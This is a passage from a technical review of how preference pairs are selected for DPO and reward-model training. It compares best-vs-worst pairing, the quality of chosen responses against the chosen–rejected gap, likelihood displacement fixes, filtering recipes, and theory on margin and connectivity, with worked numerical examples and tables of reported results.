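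Xiao and colleagues also tried μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, which gave 44.10% and 43.61%, about the same as using the lowest response. The lowest of 200 normally distributed scores averages μ − 2.75σ, so the response nearest μ − 4σ is usually the lowest one. The datasets must therefore have been nearly the same, and these results add little evidence.

They attribute the harm to overfitting, since best-vs-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the score gap between the best and worst responses keeps growing with N, which saturates the loss and leaves little to learn. But the DPO loss is computed from the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so a large score gap saturates it only if the policy's implicit reward is also much higher for the preferred response.

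The low training loss suggests that it does. The lowest-scoring of 400 responses may often be broken, for example because it stops halfway or ignores the question. A policy can learn to tell such a response from a good one without learning much else, and it rarely produces broken responses anyway. Reward model errors at the extremes could affect the win rate in the same way, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

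### The lowest of five as a shortcut

A small pool doesn't contain a distinct response near μ − 2σ, so Xiao and colleagues propose using the lowest-scoring of five responses as the rejected response, which they call an effective proxy. The developer then samples as many more responses as the budget allows and uses the highest-scoring response overall as the chosen one.

For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is μ − 1.16σ on average, which isn't close to μ − 2σ. It falls below μ − 2σ only 11% of the time and lies above μ − σ 42% of the time. The approximation in the paper's appendix, μ − σ√(2 log N), gives μ − 1.79σ, but it is accurate only for much larger pools.

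The shortcut still worked. Performance rose steadily for all four models as N increased from five to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. This makes sense if the rejected response can come from anywhere in the lower half except the extreme bottom of a large pool. The lowest of five responses is above the mean only 3% of the time, and it doesn't become more extreme as N grows.

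The result is more useful as evidence about the chosen response, because the rejected response for each prompt stayed the same as the pool grew. Any improvement therefore had to come from the chosen response, and the decline under best-vs-worst must have come from the rejected one. But better chosen responses also widened the average margin, from 2.3σ with five samples to 3.9σ with 200, so it is unclear whether the policy benefited from the better examples or the larger contrast.

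### The case for the quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Their theory starts from the distributions of the chosen responses, π_w, and of the rejected ones, π_l. If the two members of each pair are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

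A response gains probability to the extent that it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pan and colleagues infer that changes to π_l matter little if they affect only rarely chosen responses, because those get a low probability either way.

They also infer that it is unreasonable to expect the trained policy to do much better than the chosen responses. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the trained policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses.

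The ceiling depends on β, however, and they note that common values are between 0.03 and 0.1. Suppose the reference model gets a question right half the time, its own answers serve as the rejected ones, and 60% of the chosen answers are right. With β = 1, the optimal policy is right 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the odds of a right answer become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy is right 98% of the time. Similarly, if the chosen responses are the best of 8 and the rejected ones are ordinary samples, the optimum at β = 0.1 is the best-of-71 distribution. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula allows a policy to surpass its chosen responses.

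A second theorem covers online training with a fixed set of chosen responses, where the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. For small β, DPO is then almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Every pair gets a weight of about one half, and the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so the rejected responses contribute almost nothing to the average update. Best-vs-worst data doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it rejects the lowest-scoring samples rather than typical ones.

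Pan and colleagues used the model Tülu-3-8B-SFT and prompts with responses from several other models. A large reward model sorted the responses to each prompt into five levels, from best to worst. On the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, they first kept the rejected response at the worst level. Raising the chosen response from low to best increased the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the chosen response at the best level and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

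Raising the chosen response's score while the rejected one's stays fixed also widens the gap between them, so a further experiment was run to separate the effect of the chosen score from that of the gap. The score and gap columns are in the reward model's units, and every result is an average of three runs.

| What changed | Mean chosen score | Mean gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, wide gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3% to 33.0% |
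| Better chosen responses, narrow gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3% to 28.4% |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6% to 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4% to 29.2% |

An extra unit of quality was worth between two and four points, while an extra unit of gap was worth less than one. This is good evidence for the paper's claim in the setting it studied. But the chosen responses there came from other models and were often far better than what the policy could write. Fine-tuning on only the best ones, with no rejected responses, raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, so the policy had a lot to gain from imitating them. It has less to gain from imitating responses sampled from itself.

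The rejected response also mattered slightly more than they suggest. They report no consistent trend as it gets worse, but on UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, improved at every step. They also cite Khaki and colleagues as finding that best-vs-worst and best-vs-random perform similarly, but that paper describes best-vs-worst as consistently better.

### The case for the gap

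Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would do nothing or make the model worse. The useful information is in the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which they call the delta.

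Their simplest experiment counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two increased the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO with the preference reversed reduced the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

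They then measured general quality as the average score on eight benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.9. Fine-tuning it on responses from weaker models reduced this to 56.1, but DPO on pairs of those responses raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained the model to prefer its own most likely answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. This raised the average to 64.3, while training on the reverse preference lowered it to 63.2. The gains are small, but the drop with reversed pairs shows that the direction of the preference matters.

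The largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Pan and colleagues used. Its developers had built their preference data with responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, without a judge. The resulting model matched the original recipe's average on 11 benchmarks. They found that as long as the chosen responses were not much worse than those of the model being trained, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

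The proof covers logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Both teachers can be misleading on their own, but the difference between them still points toward the correct labels, and learning from it improves an already strong student with high probability.

The formula from Pan and colleagues gives the same result in a simple case. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, while 60% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones are right. Right answers are then 1.2 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, and wrong answers 0.8 times as common. With β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, which raises them to 6 to 1, or 86% accuracy. Imitating the chosen answers would have lowered its accuracy toward 60%.

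The two positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because they rest on different measures. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones raised scores by 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, which judges whole answers, but by only 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 1.1 on grade-school mathematics. Geng and colleagues average over many benchmarks like the last two, where copying a better style of answer helps less.

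The results from Xiao and colleagues bear on the dispute more directly, because their responses come from the policy's own pool. When the chosen response was always the highest-scoring of 400, the win rate ranged from 28.42% to 49.09% depending only on which response was rejected. Good chosen responses are therefore not enough when the rejected ones are nearly as good. Pan and colleagues accept this, since under their formula the policy learns nothing when the chosen and rejected distributions are identical. But once the rejected response's score was as low as the mean, widening the gap further brought almost no gain, as Pan and colleagues would predict.

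### How both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, and *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) explains why training tends to do this. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability all the way to 1 adds only log 2.5, or 0.92 nats, to the log-ratio difference in the loss. Cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.01 adds 2.30 nats, and cutting it further adds more without limit. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero by making the rejected response less likely, even if the chosen one becomes less likely too.

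The model also computes the probabilities of both responses with the same parameters, and the responses often share wording. If both open with the same sentence, a gradient step that makes that sentence less likely in one makes it less likely in the other. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, any probability the pair loses must go to other responses, which aren't evaluated in the training data.

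Cho and colleagues observed this in a language model with half a billion parameters. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell, and the rejected one's fell faster. They trained for 100 passes over 1% of a dataset to make the effect visible, so its size is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary runs of one or two passes.

Three changes to the loss address the problem:

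- DPO+NLL adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, with a weight α. The weight is hard to set. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term starts out pulling on the chosen response 20 times as hard as DPO does, and the imbalance grows as DPO's own gradient shrinks.
- DPOP adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It does nothing to push the probability above that level.
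- BDPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, limits what the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. With equal shares, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so suppression contributes at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response.

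On an instruction-following test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.73 with DPO, 73.53 with DPO+NLL and 74.28 with BDPO. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking is uncertain.

The problem was much worse for the selective-reasoning model in *Ada-RS*. With pairs selected by score gap and no fine-tuning term, the model reasoned every time and chose the correct tool call in 63.82% of cases. Adding the term raised accuracy to 89.24% and cut reasoning to 6.10% of cases. Both runs used the same pairing rule, so a rule that works with one loss can fail with another.

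This may also help explain why the lowest response in a large pool is a poor choice for the rejected response. If the policy already considers that response unlikely, DPO can reduce the loss by making it even less likely, with little effect on anything the policy would normally write. Tracking the two log-probabilities during training would test this, but Xiao and colleagues report only the loss.

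### Filters and stopping rules in practice

Current recipes often still pair the best response with the worst but restrict which pairs this can produce. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe such a recipe for a family of open Japanese models. They sample four responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, grades each for helpfulness on a whole-number scale from 1 to 10. A pool of four avoids the extreme outliers of a pool of 400, since the lowest of four averages only μ − 1.03σ.

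Whole-number grades produce ties. When several responses share the top grade, the recipe picks one at random as the chosen response, and when several share the bottom grade, it picks up to two as rejected responses. If a prompt's four responses are graded 9, 9, 7 and 7, the recipe therefore gives two pairs with the same chosen response.

The recipe then applies three filters. The top grade must be above 6, the gap must be at least 2, and neither final answer may be more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Grades of 9, 8, 8 and 8 fail because the gap is too small, and grades of 6, 3, 2 and 2 fail because the top grade is too low. Safety prompts use a five-point scale, on which the top grade must be above 3 and the gap at least 1. In effect, the developers don't have to decide whether a good chosen response or a clear gap matters more, because they require both.

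The filters left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Higher reasoning effort often produced fewer pairs. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's count fell from 2,251 at low effort to 478 at high effort. One likely reason is that more of the four answers were correct and received the same grade, although the developers also dropped any response too long for the training context.

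The length filter guards against a policy that learns to write longer answers instead of better ones. It limits the length difference within each pair, but it does not stop chosen answers from being consistently longer across the dataset. If every chosen answer were 30% longer than the rejected one, all the pairs would pass. DPO can greatly amplify a small difference that is consistent. In the heading experiment, the pairs had three headings against two, a ratio of exactly 1.5, and the trained policy wrote 81 headings per response. Balancing the dataset so that the chosen answer is shorter about half the time would address the consistent length difference.

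Another way to improve on a fixed recipe is to vary N by prompt. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu et al., 2025) draws three responses, estimates the mean and spread of their scores, and updates the estimate after each new draw. It stops when the expected improvement over the current best score falls below a set threshold that reflects the compute each sample uses. For a known normal distribution with standard deviation σ, one more draw improves the best score by 0.083σ on average if that score is one standard deviation above the mean, and by only 0.008σ if it is two above. Because the expected improvement is proportional to σ, sampling stops early when responses to a prompt score similarly and continues longer when their scores vary widely.

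Wan and colleagues used this to build best-vs-worst pairs from 7,500 mathematics problems, drawing three to 16 samples for each. They discarded any problem whose responses all had the same score. Over seven rounds of sampling and DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model reached about the same accuracy as one trained with 16 samples for every problem, and the average number of samples it needed fell during training.

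The stopping rule considers only the highest score, although the pair also needs a response to reject. Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that this does little harm, since a rejected response doesn't have to be extreme. A more serious problem is that the two versions used different scores. BEACON adjusted its scores for whether the final answer was correct, for example by doubling a positive score if the answer was right and halving it if it was wrong. The version with 16 samples used the reward model's scores unchanged. BEACON may therefore have matched the 16-sample version partly through better labels, and the experiment doesn't show how many samples the stopping rule would save on its own.

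## What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

Developers can also use best-of-N pairs to train a reward model. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and colleagues derive the scores that such a model learns and analyse how many pairs it needs. The analysis extends a more general theory by the same three researchers, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

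Under the assumptions of this analysis, every response has a true reward, no two true rewards are equal, and a selector always picks the response with the highest true reward in the pool. The reward model trains on the resulting pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, without access to the true rewards.

### The scores that training recovers

Suppose first that the chosen response is the best of N, and the rejected one is a fresh draw from the base distribution, independent of the pool. The fresh draw outranks the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1), so at N = 4 the rejected response is the better one in a fifth of the pairs, even though the selector made no mistakes.

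Take two responses, y and z, and write P_best for the best-of-N probability. A pair with y chosen and z rejected occurs in proportion to P_best(y) · P_base(z), and the opposite pair occurs in proportion to P_best(z) · P_base(y). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that y is the chosen response:

(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) / (P_best(z) / P_base(z))

In a Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two scores. With enough data, the reward model therefore learns

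score(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + constant

The constant is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. The Bradley–Terry form is exact here because the two responses are independent, and it requires no assumption about how people choose.

Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, each with a base probability of 0.2, and N is 4. The last column of the table shows the scores when the rejected response is the worst of four from a separate pool, in which case the worst-of-N probability replaces P_base in the formula.

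| Response | Best-of-4 probability | Score, independent rejected response | Score, worst-of-4 rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.0016 | −4.83 | −5.91 |
| Fourth | 0.024 | −2.12 | −2.46 |
| Third | 0.104 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.34 | 2.46 |
| Best | 0.5904 | 1.08 | 5.91 |

Both sets of scores rank the five responses correctly, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this always holds. But the scores don't preserve the gaps between the true rewards. With an independent rejected response, the score gaps shrink from 2.71 at the bottom to 0.75 at the top, whatever the true rewards are. The selector picks the best response equally often whether it is far better than the second or only slightly better, so the pairs look the same in both cases.

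For a language model with many improbable responses, the score is close to (N − 1) log u when the rejected response is independent, where u is the score quantile. When the rejected response is the worst of N, the score is close to (N − 1) log(u / (1 − u)). The best responses therefore get similar scores in the first case and widely spread scores in the second. At N = 8, for example, a response at the 99th percentile scores 0.67 above one at the 90th if the rejected response is independent, and 16.8 above it if the rejected response is the worst of N.

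### When both responses come from one pool

Best-vs-random and best-vs-worst selection take both responses from the same pool, so the ranking used to build the pairs never places the rejected response above the chosen one. A Bradley–Terry model gives a preference probability of 1 only when the score difference is infinite, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. The spacing between scores then depends on the model's limits and on when training stops.

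Pukdee and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores must stay within a fixed range, the best solution for pairs from one pool approaches the best solution for independent pairs as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two solutions' margins is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-vs-random, and at most a constant times ρ^N for best-vs-worst, where ρ is below 1.

For best-vs-random pairs with continuous scores, exactly 1/(N + 1) of the pairs would have to change to turn one kind of dataset into the other. That share is 20% at N = 4, 11% at N = 8 and 1.5% at N = 64.

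The exponential rate for best-vs-worst is of little use when the best or worst possible response is rare. In the proof, ρ is one minus the probability of the rarer of the two, so if that probability is one in a million, ρ^64 is still 0.9999. The proof relies on large pools containing both responses, but pools of long answers from a language model rarely do. For such answers, the difference between the datasets shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N instead.

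When no Bradley–Terry model fits the data, training finds the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the data in average KL divergence. In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues simulated this by disturbing a set of preferences so that no scores could reproduce them. With 131,072 pairs, the model recovered the intended scores about as well as it did from undisturbed preferences, but its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points instead of 2.8.

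### Margin and connectivity

With a limited number of pairs, the learned scores contain errors, and a large enough error puts two responses in the wrong order. How often this happens depends on the margin between the two target scores and on the connectivity of the training pairs. An error smaller than the margin can't reverse the order. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter at test time.

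The margin grows linearly with N. For an independent rejected response it is

margin(y, z) = N · log(F(y) / F(z)) + a remainder that stays bounded

where F is the inclusive score quantile. The best two of the five responses have quantiles of 1 and 0.8, so each extra candidate adds about 0.22 to their margin.

Connectivity compares two possible reward functions, f and g. Let Δf be the difference between the scores that f gives to the two responses in a pair, and Δg the same for g. Then

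λ = the lowest possible value of (average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs)

If two reward functions disagree on the test pairs but agree on nearly all the training pairs, the data can't show which is right, and λ is close to zero.

The five responses show the trade-off when the rejected response is the worst of N from a separate pool:

| N | Margin between the best two responses | Share of pairs that include the third response |
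|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 37% |
| 4 | 3.45 | 19% |
| 8 | 7.25 | 3.2% |
| 16 | 14.64 | 0.06% |

At N = 16, nearly every pair compares the best response with the worst. Two reward functions that differ only on the third response would agree on 99.94% of the training pairs, so connectivity shrinks exponentially in this case.

Connectivity declines less with N when the rejected response is an independent draw from the base distribution. Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small here too, but only their lower bound falls exponentially, and their upper bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with N. The definition of connectivity also implies a floor. Because the rejected response is drawn independently of the chosen one, the average of (Δf − Δg)² is at least the variance of f − g under the base distribution. If both responses were random draws, the average would be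 twice that variance. So if the test pairs are random pairs from the base distribution, connectivity is at least about half its value for random training pairs, however large N is.

Connectivity can also help compare existing datasets. In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested it on comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

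| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity would explain why SHP beat the two datasets that emphasize safety despite having the smallest margins. But it doesn't explain why PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test, and four datasets are too few to separate these influences.

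### The accuracy bound

Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly. It covers pairs with an independent rejected response. For any threshold k above zero, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ P(|log(F(y) / F(z))| ≥ k + M/N) − D · C_n / (N² k² λ)

Here y and z are the two responses in a test pair, M and D are constants, and C_n is a term that shrinks as the number of training pairs n grows. The first part is the share of test pairs that certainly have a margin of at least N·k. The second part is an upper limit on the share for which the reward model's error could exceed N·k. The reward model correctly orders any pair whose margin is above N·k and whose error is below it.

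With few training pairs, C_n is large, so dividing it by N² helps a lot. With many pairs, the second part is already small, so increasing N improves it little, and the loss of connectivity can outweigh the gain.

A developer can't use the bound to choose N, because its constants are unknown. The bound also treats the range of the reward model's scores as fixed, although the scores to be learned spread out as N grows. For the five responses, these scores span 5.9 at N = 4 and 25.7 at N = 16. C_n contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range. Widening the range to fit the larger span would multiply that factor by hundreds of millions, while N² rises only sixteenfold. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a larger N than the bound is.

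### Scarce labels or scarce generations

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce, so that each label produces a pair with a wide margin. When labels are plentiful, for example because a language model provides them, they recommend a smaller N and more pairs.

The advice for scarce labels assumes that picking the best of N takes little more work than comparing two responses. The example given is images, where a person may be able to spot the best of several quickly. With long texts that people judge two at a time, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, which could instead have labelled 15 separate pairs.

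Having too few prompts can also limit a reward model. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse reward models trained on numerical scores for several responses per prompt. In their bounds, more responses per prompt reduce the error from noisy scores, but part of the error falls only as the number of prompts grows. They train on every pair of responses instead of selecting the best, but the limit probably applies to best-of-N pairs as well, since sampling more responses to one prompt doesn't teach the model how to judge answers to other prompts.

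Pukdee and colleagues first tested the choice of N on simulated data. Sixteen items served as both prompts and responses, a small neural network defined the true reward, and the rejected response was an independent draw. With few pairs, larger N gave more accurate reward models. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by 10 points.

They attribute the reversal to lost connectivity, and their measurements do show connectivity falling as N grows. But the floor derived above limits that fall, and a more direct cause may be how rarely the lower-ranked responses win. A response from the lower half of the 16 is the best of its pool 25% of the time at N = 2, but only 0.4% of the time at N = 8. With 131,072 pairs spread over 16 prompts, the eight lower responses to a prompt would together win about 2,000 times at N = 2 but only 32 times at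 N = 8, which is very little evidence for ranking them. About 23% of the test pairs compare two lower responses, and guessing on all of them would reduce accuracy by nearly 12 points.

The second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the true reward, both for selecting responses and for labelling the test pairs. The new reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama model. Larger N again helped when pairs were scarce, and 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The two options require different amounts of work:

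| | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons to find the best, two at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

The larger pools needed twice as much generation and, with a pairwise judge, almost four times as many comparisons. They save work only if the developer is short of prompts or can pick the best of 16 in one step.

N = 2 caught up with the larger pools as the number of pairs grew, but unlike in the simulation, it never overtook them. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs don't cover all responses evenly. The small size of the trained layer may also contribute. All prompts share its few thousand parameters, so pairs that match a very good response with a very bad one may be enough to set them.

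Best-vs-worst pairs gave higher accuracy than best-vs-random pairs when there were few pairs, and about the same accuracy when there were many. N had broadly the same effect with three other models, though the results varied more with few pairs.

### Shaping the base distribution

A larger N widens every margin. A developer can widen particular margins by changing the base distribution, either by choosing a different model or by filtering its output before selection. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when a base response is more likely to fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues call this probability the between mass.

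The margin also depends on where that probability lies, because the formula contains a ratio of quantiles. Responses at the 10th and 30th percentiles have the same probability mass between them as responses at the 70th and 90th. With an independent rejected response, each extra candidate adds 1.10 to the margin between the lower two but only 0.25 to the margin between the upper two. With a worst-of-N rejected response, it adds 1.35 to both margins.

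To test the idea, the researchers reshaped the base distribution in bands of 30 percentiles. They kept every response inside the band and only a fifth of those outside it, which raises the band's share from 30% to 68%. They also tried the reverse, which lowers the band's share to 8%. They trained each reward model on 512 best-vs-random pairs at N = 4 and averaged the results over ten runs.

For safety, they had recommended adding mediocre responses, so that more probability lies between harmful and acceptable ones. This fits fairly well with the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, where adding responses from the lowest band improved accuracy the most and adding responses from the highest band reduced it substantially.

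The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are harder to interpret. Removing middle-scoring responses raised accuracy, and adding top-scoring ones lowered it, although the paper had recommended concentrating on nearly correct solutions. Its explanation is that the model was already strong, with responses scoring around 25, while the wrong answers in the test averaged around 15, so the region that mattered was well below the middle of the pool. That is plausible, but a developer would need to know where the test responses fall before choosing which score range to add.

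The selector in the GSM8K test, Skywork-Reward-V2, also often scored wrong solutions above correct ones, so the researchers kept only test pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher. The test therefore measures agreement with Skywork only where Skywork was right. On UltraFeedback, accuracy improved when the researchers removed some middle-to-high-scoring responses and fell when they added more. They took this as a reason to spread probability across that range.

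### West-of-N and a selector that makes mistakes

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, had already trained reward models on best-of-N pairs, using a selector that was often wrong. The name combines best-of-N and worst-of-N. Their method is a form of self-training, in which one model labels data for another:

1. Train a pairwise judge, the teacher, on human comparisons.
2. Sample 64 responses to each unlabelled prompt from the policy.
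3. Run a tournament with the teacher to find the best and worst responses.
4. Optionally, drop pairs about which the teacher is unsure or whose responses are improbable under the policy.
5. Train a scoring model, the student, on equal amounts of human and synthetic pairs.

The tournament starts with 32 random matches. The winners then play each other until one remains, and so do the losers. This takes 94 comparisons.

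Pace and colleagues used half of the human comparisons for the first step and the prompts from the other half for the second. The table shows results for an 11-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. They measured the win rate by having each reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and a separate judge compare that pick with an ordinary sample.

| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of the best-of-64 pick |
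|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus self-training pairs, N = 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-vs-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-vs-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on best-vs-worst pairs raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 points across the datasets tested. By comparison, Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the human data raised it by about 1 point. The gains from best-vs-worst pairs were smaller where the teacher was less accurate.

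Both filters brought further improvement. Keeping only the pairs the teacher was most confident about raised accuracy and the quality of the best-of-64 pick. Dropping improbable responses did less for accuracy but more for the pick. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues had found that removing low-confidence human comparisons made a reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that human labels on close pairs still contain information about quality, while the teacher's are mostly noise.

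The result for N = 2 complicates the advice to use small pools when labels are plentiful. Plentiful labels usually come from a model, and a model makes more mistakes on pairs that are close in quality, which are common in a pool of two. In West-of-N, a larger N therefore helped partly by making the labels more accurate, which can't happen when the selector is already perfect. Self-training may exaggerate the problem, because the teacher had learned from the same human comparisons as the student. A stronger outside judge could provide useful labels even at N = 2.

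Pace and colleagues also prove that if the teacher's predicted probability is never off by more than ε, a best-vs-worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N goes to infinity, or 80% for ε = 0.1. The error bound has to hold for every possible pair, including the extreme pairs that best-vs-worst selection tends to pick, and the proof also assumes that in some pairs one response is certain to win. They saw no sign of the student getting worse as N rose to 64.

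In a further experiment, they repeated the procedure, using each new reward model as the next teacher and sampling from a policy trained against it. Accuracy gains on the human comparisons shrank, but the quality of the best-of-64 pick kept rising. The human comparisons involved responses that the policy would rarely write, and as in *T-pro 2.0*, accuracy on such fixed pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the pick.

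### From reward model to policy

The theory from Pukdee and colleagues covers the reward model's ranking accuracy, but not the policy trained on its scores or DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared pairing rules for both reward modeling and DPO. Each prompt had 30 responses from different language models, and a language model graded them. The table shows gains in points over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and on the average of four benchmarks for the DPO policy.

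| Pairing rule | Responses graded per prompt | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Best of 4 vs random | 4 | +28.7 | +3.6 |
| Best vs worst of 30 | 30 | +31.8 | +11.1 |
| Large vs small Qwen model | 0 | +10.0 | +13.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +33.9 | +12.0 |

DeltaUCB, one of the paper's methods, estimates each response's reward and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks the two responses whose rewards could plausibly differ the most. It needs only two grades per prompt, although the developer still has to generate all 30 responses.

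For reward models, the choice between random, best-of-4 and best-vs-worst pairs made a difference of only 4 points, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under 2 points as insignificant. For DPO, the gain from best-vs-worst pairs was more than double the gain from random ones. Always preferring a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response to a 0.6-billion-parameter one's produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity, which fits with connectivity. Every pair compares the same two models, so a reward model can learn to recognize which of them wrote a response, which doesn't help it rank responses from other sources.

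## When selection needs only the order of scores and when it needs their size

Best-vs-worst pairing uses a reward model's scores only to rank responses. Other rules also depend on how far apart the scores are, or on whether a given score means the same thing for every prompt. Researchers use "calibrated" for several of these properties, and a reward model can have one without another.

### What "calibrated" can mean

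A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where the Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.8, people should prefer the first response 80% of the time.

"Calibrated" has a different meaning in best-of-N theory. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it outscores a fresh response from the policy to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half. Apart from ties, this is the response's score quantile. The quantiles of the policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whether the reward model is good or bad, so converting scores to quantiles doesn't make them more accurate.

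Scores can also be comparable across prompts, so that two responses with the same score are equally good even if they answer different questions. Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs doesn't ensure this, because the scores' arbitrary zero point can differ between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a response with a given score may have a different probability of being good on a coding question than on a creative writing prompt.

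Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true qualities below.

| Response | True quality | Shifted model | Stretched model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, worse | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, better | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, worse | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

People prefer the better response to each prompt with probability σ(1), or 0.73. The shifted model gives the same probability, but its scores aren't comparable across prompts, since it gives a response of quality 1 to one prompt a higher score than a response of quality 2 to another. The stretched model gives equal scores to equally good responses, but it puts the probability at 0.98. Both models rank each pair correctly, so they produce the same quantiles and the same training pairs.

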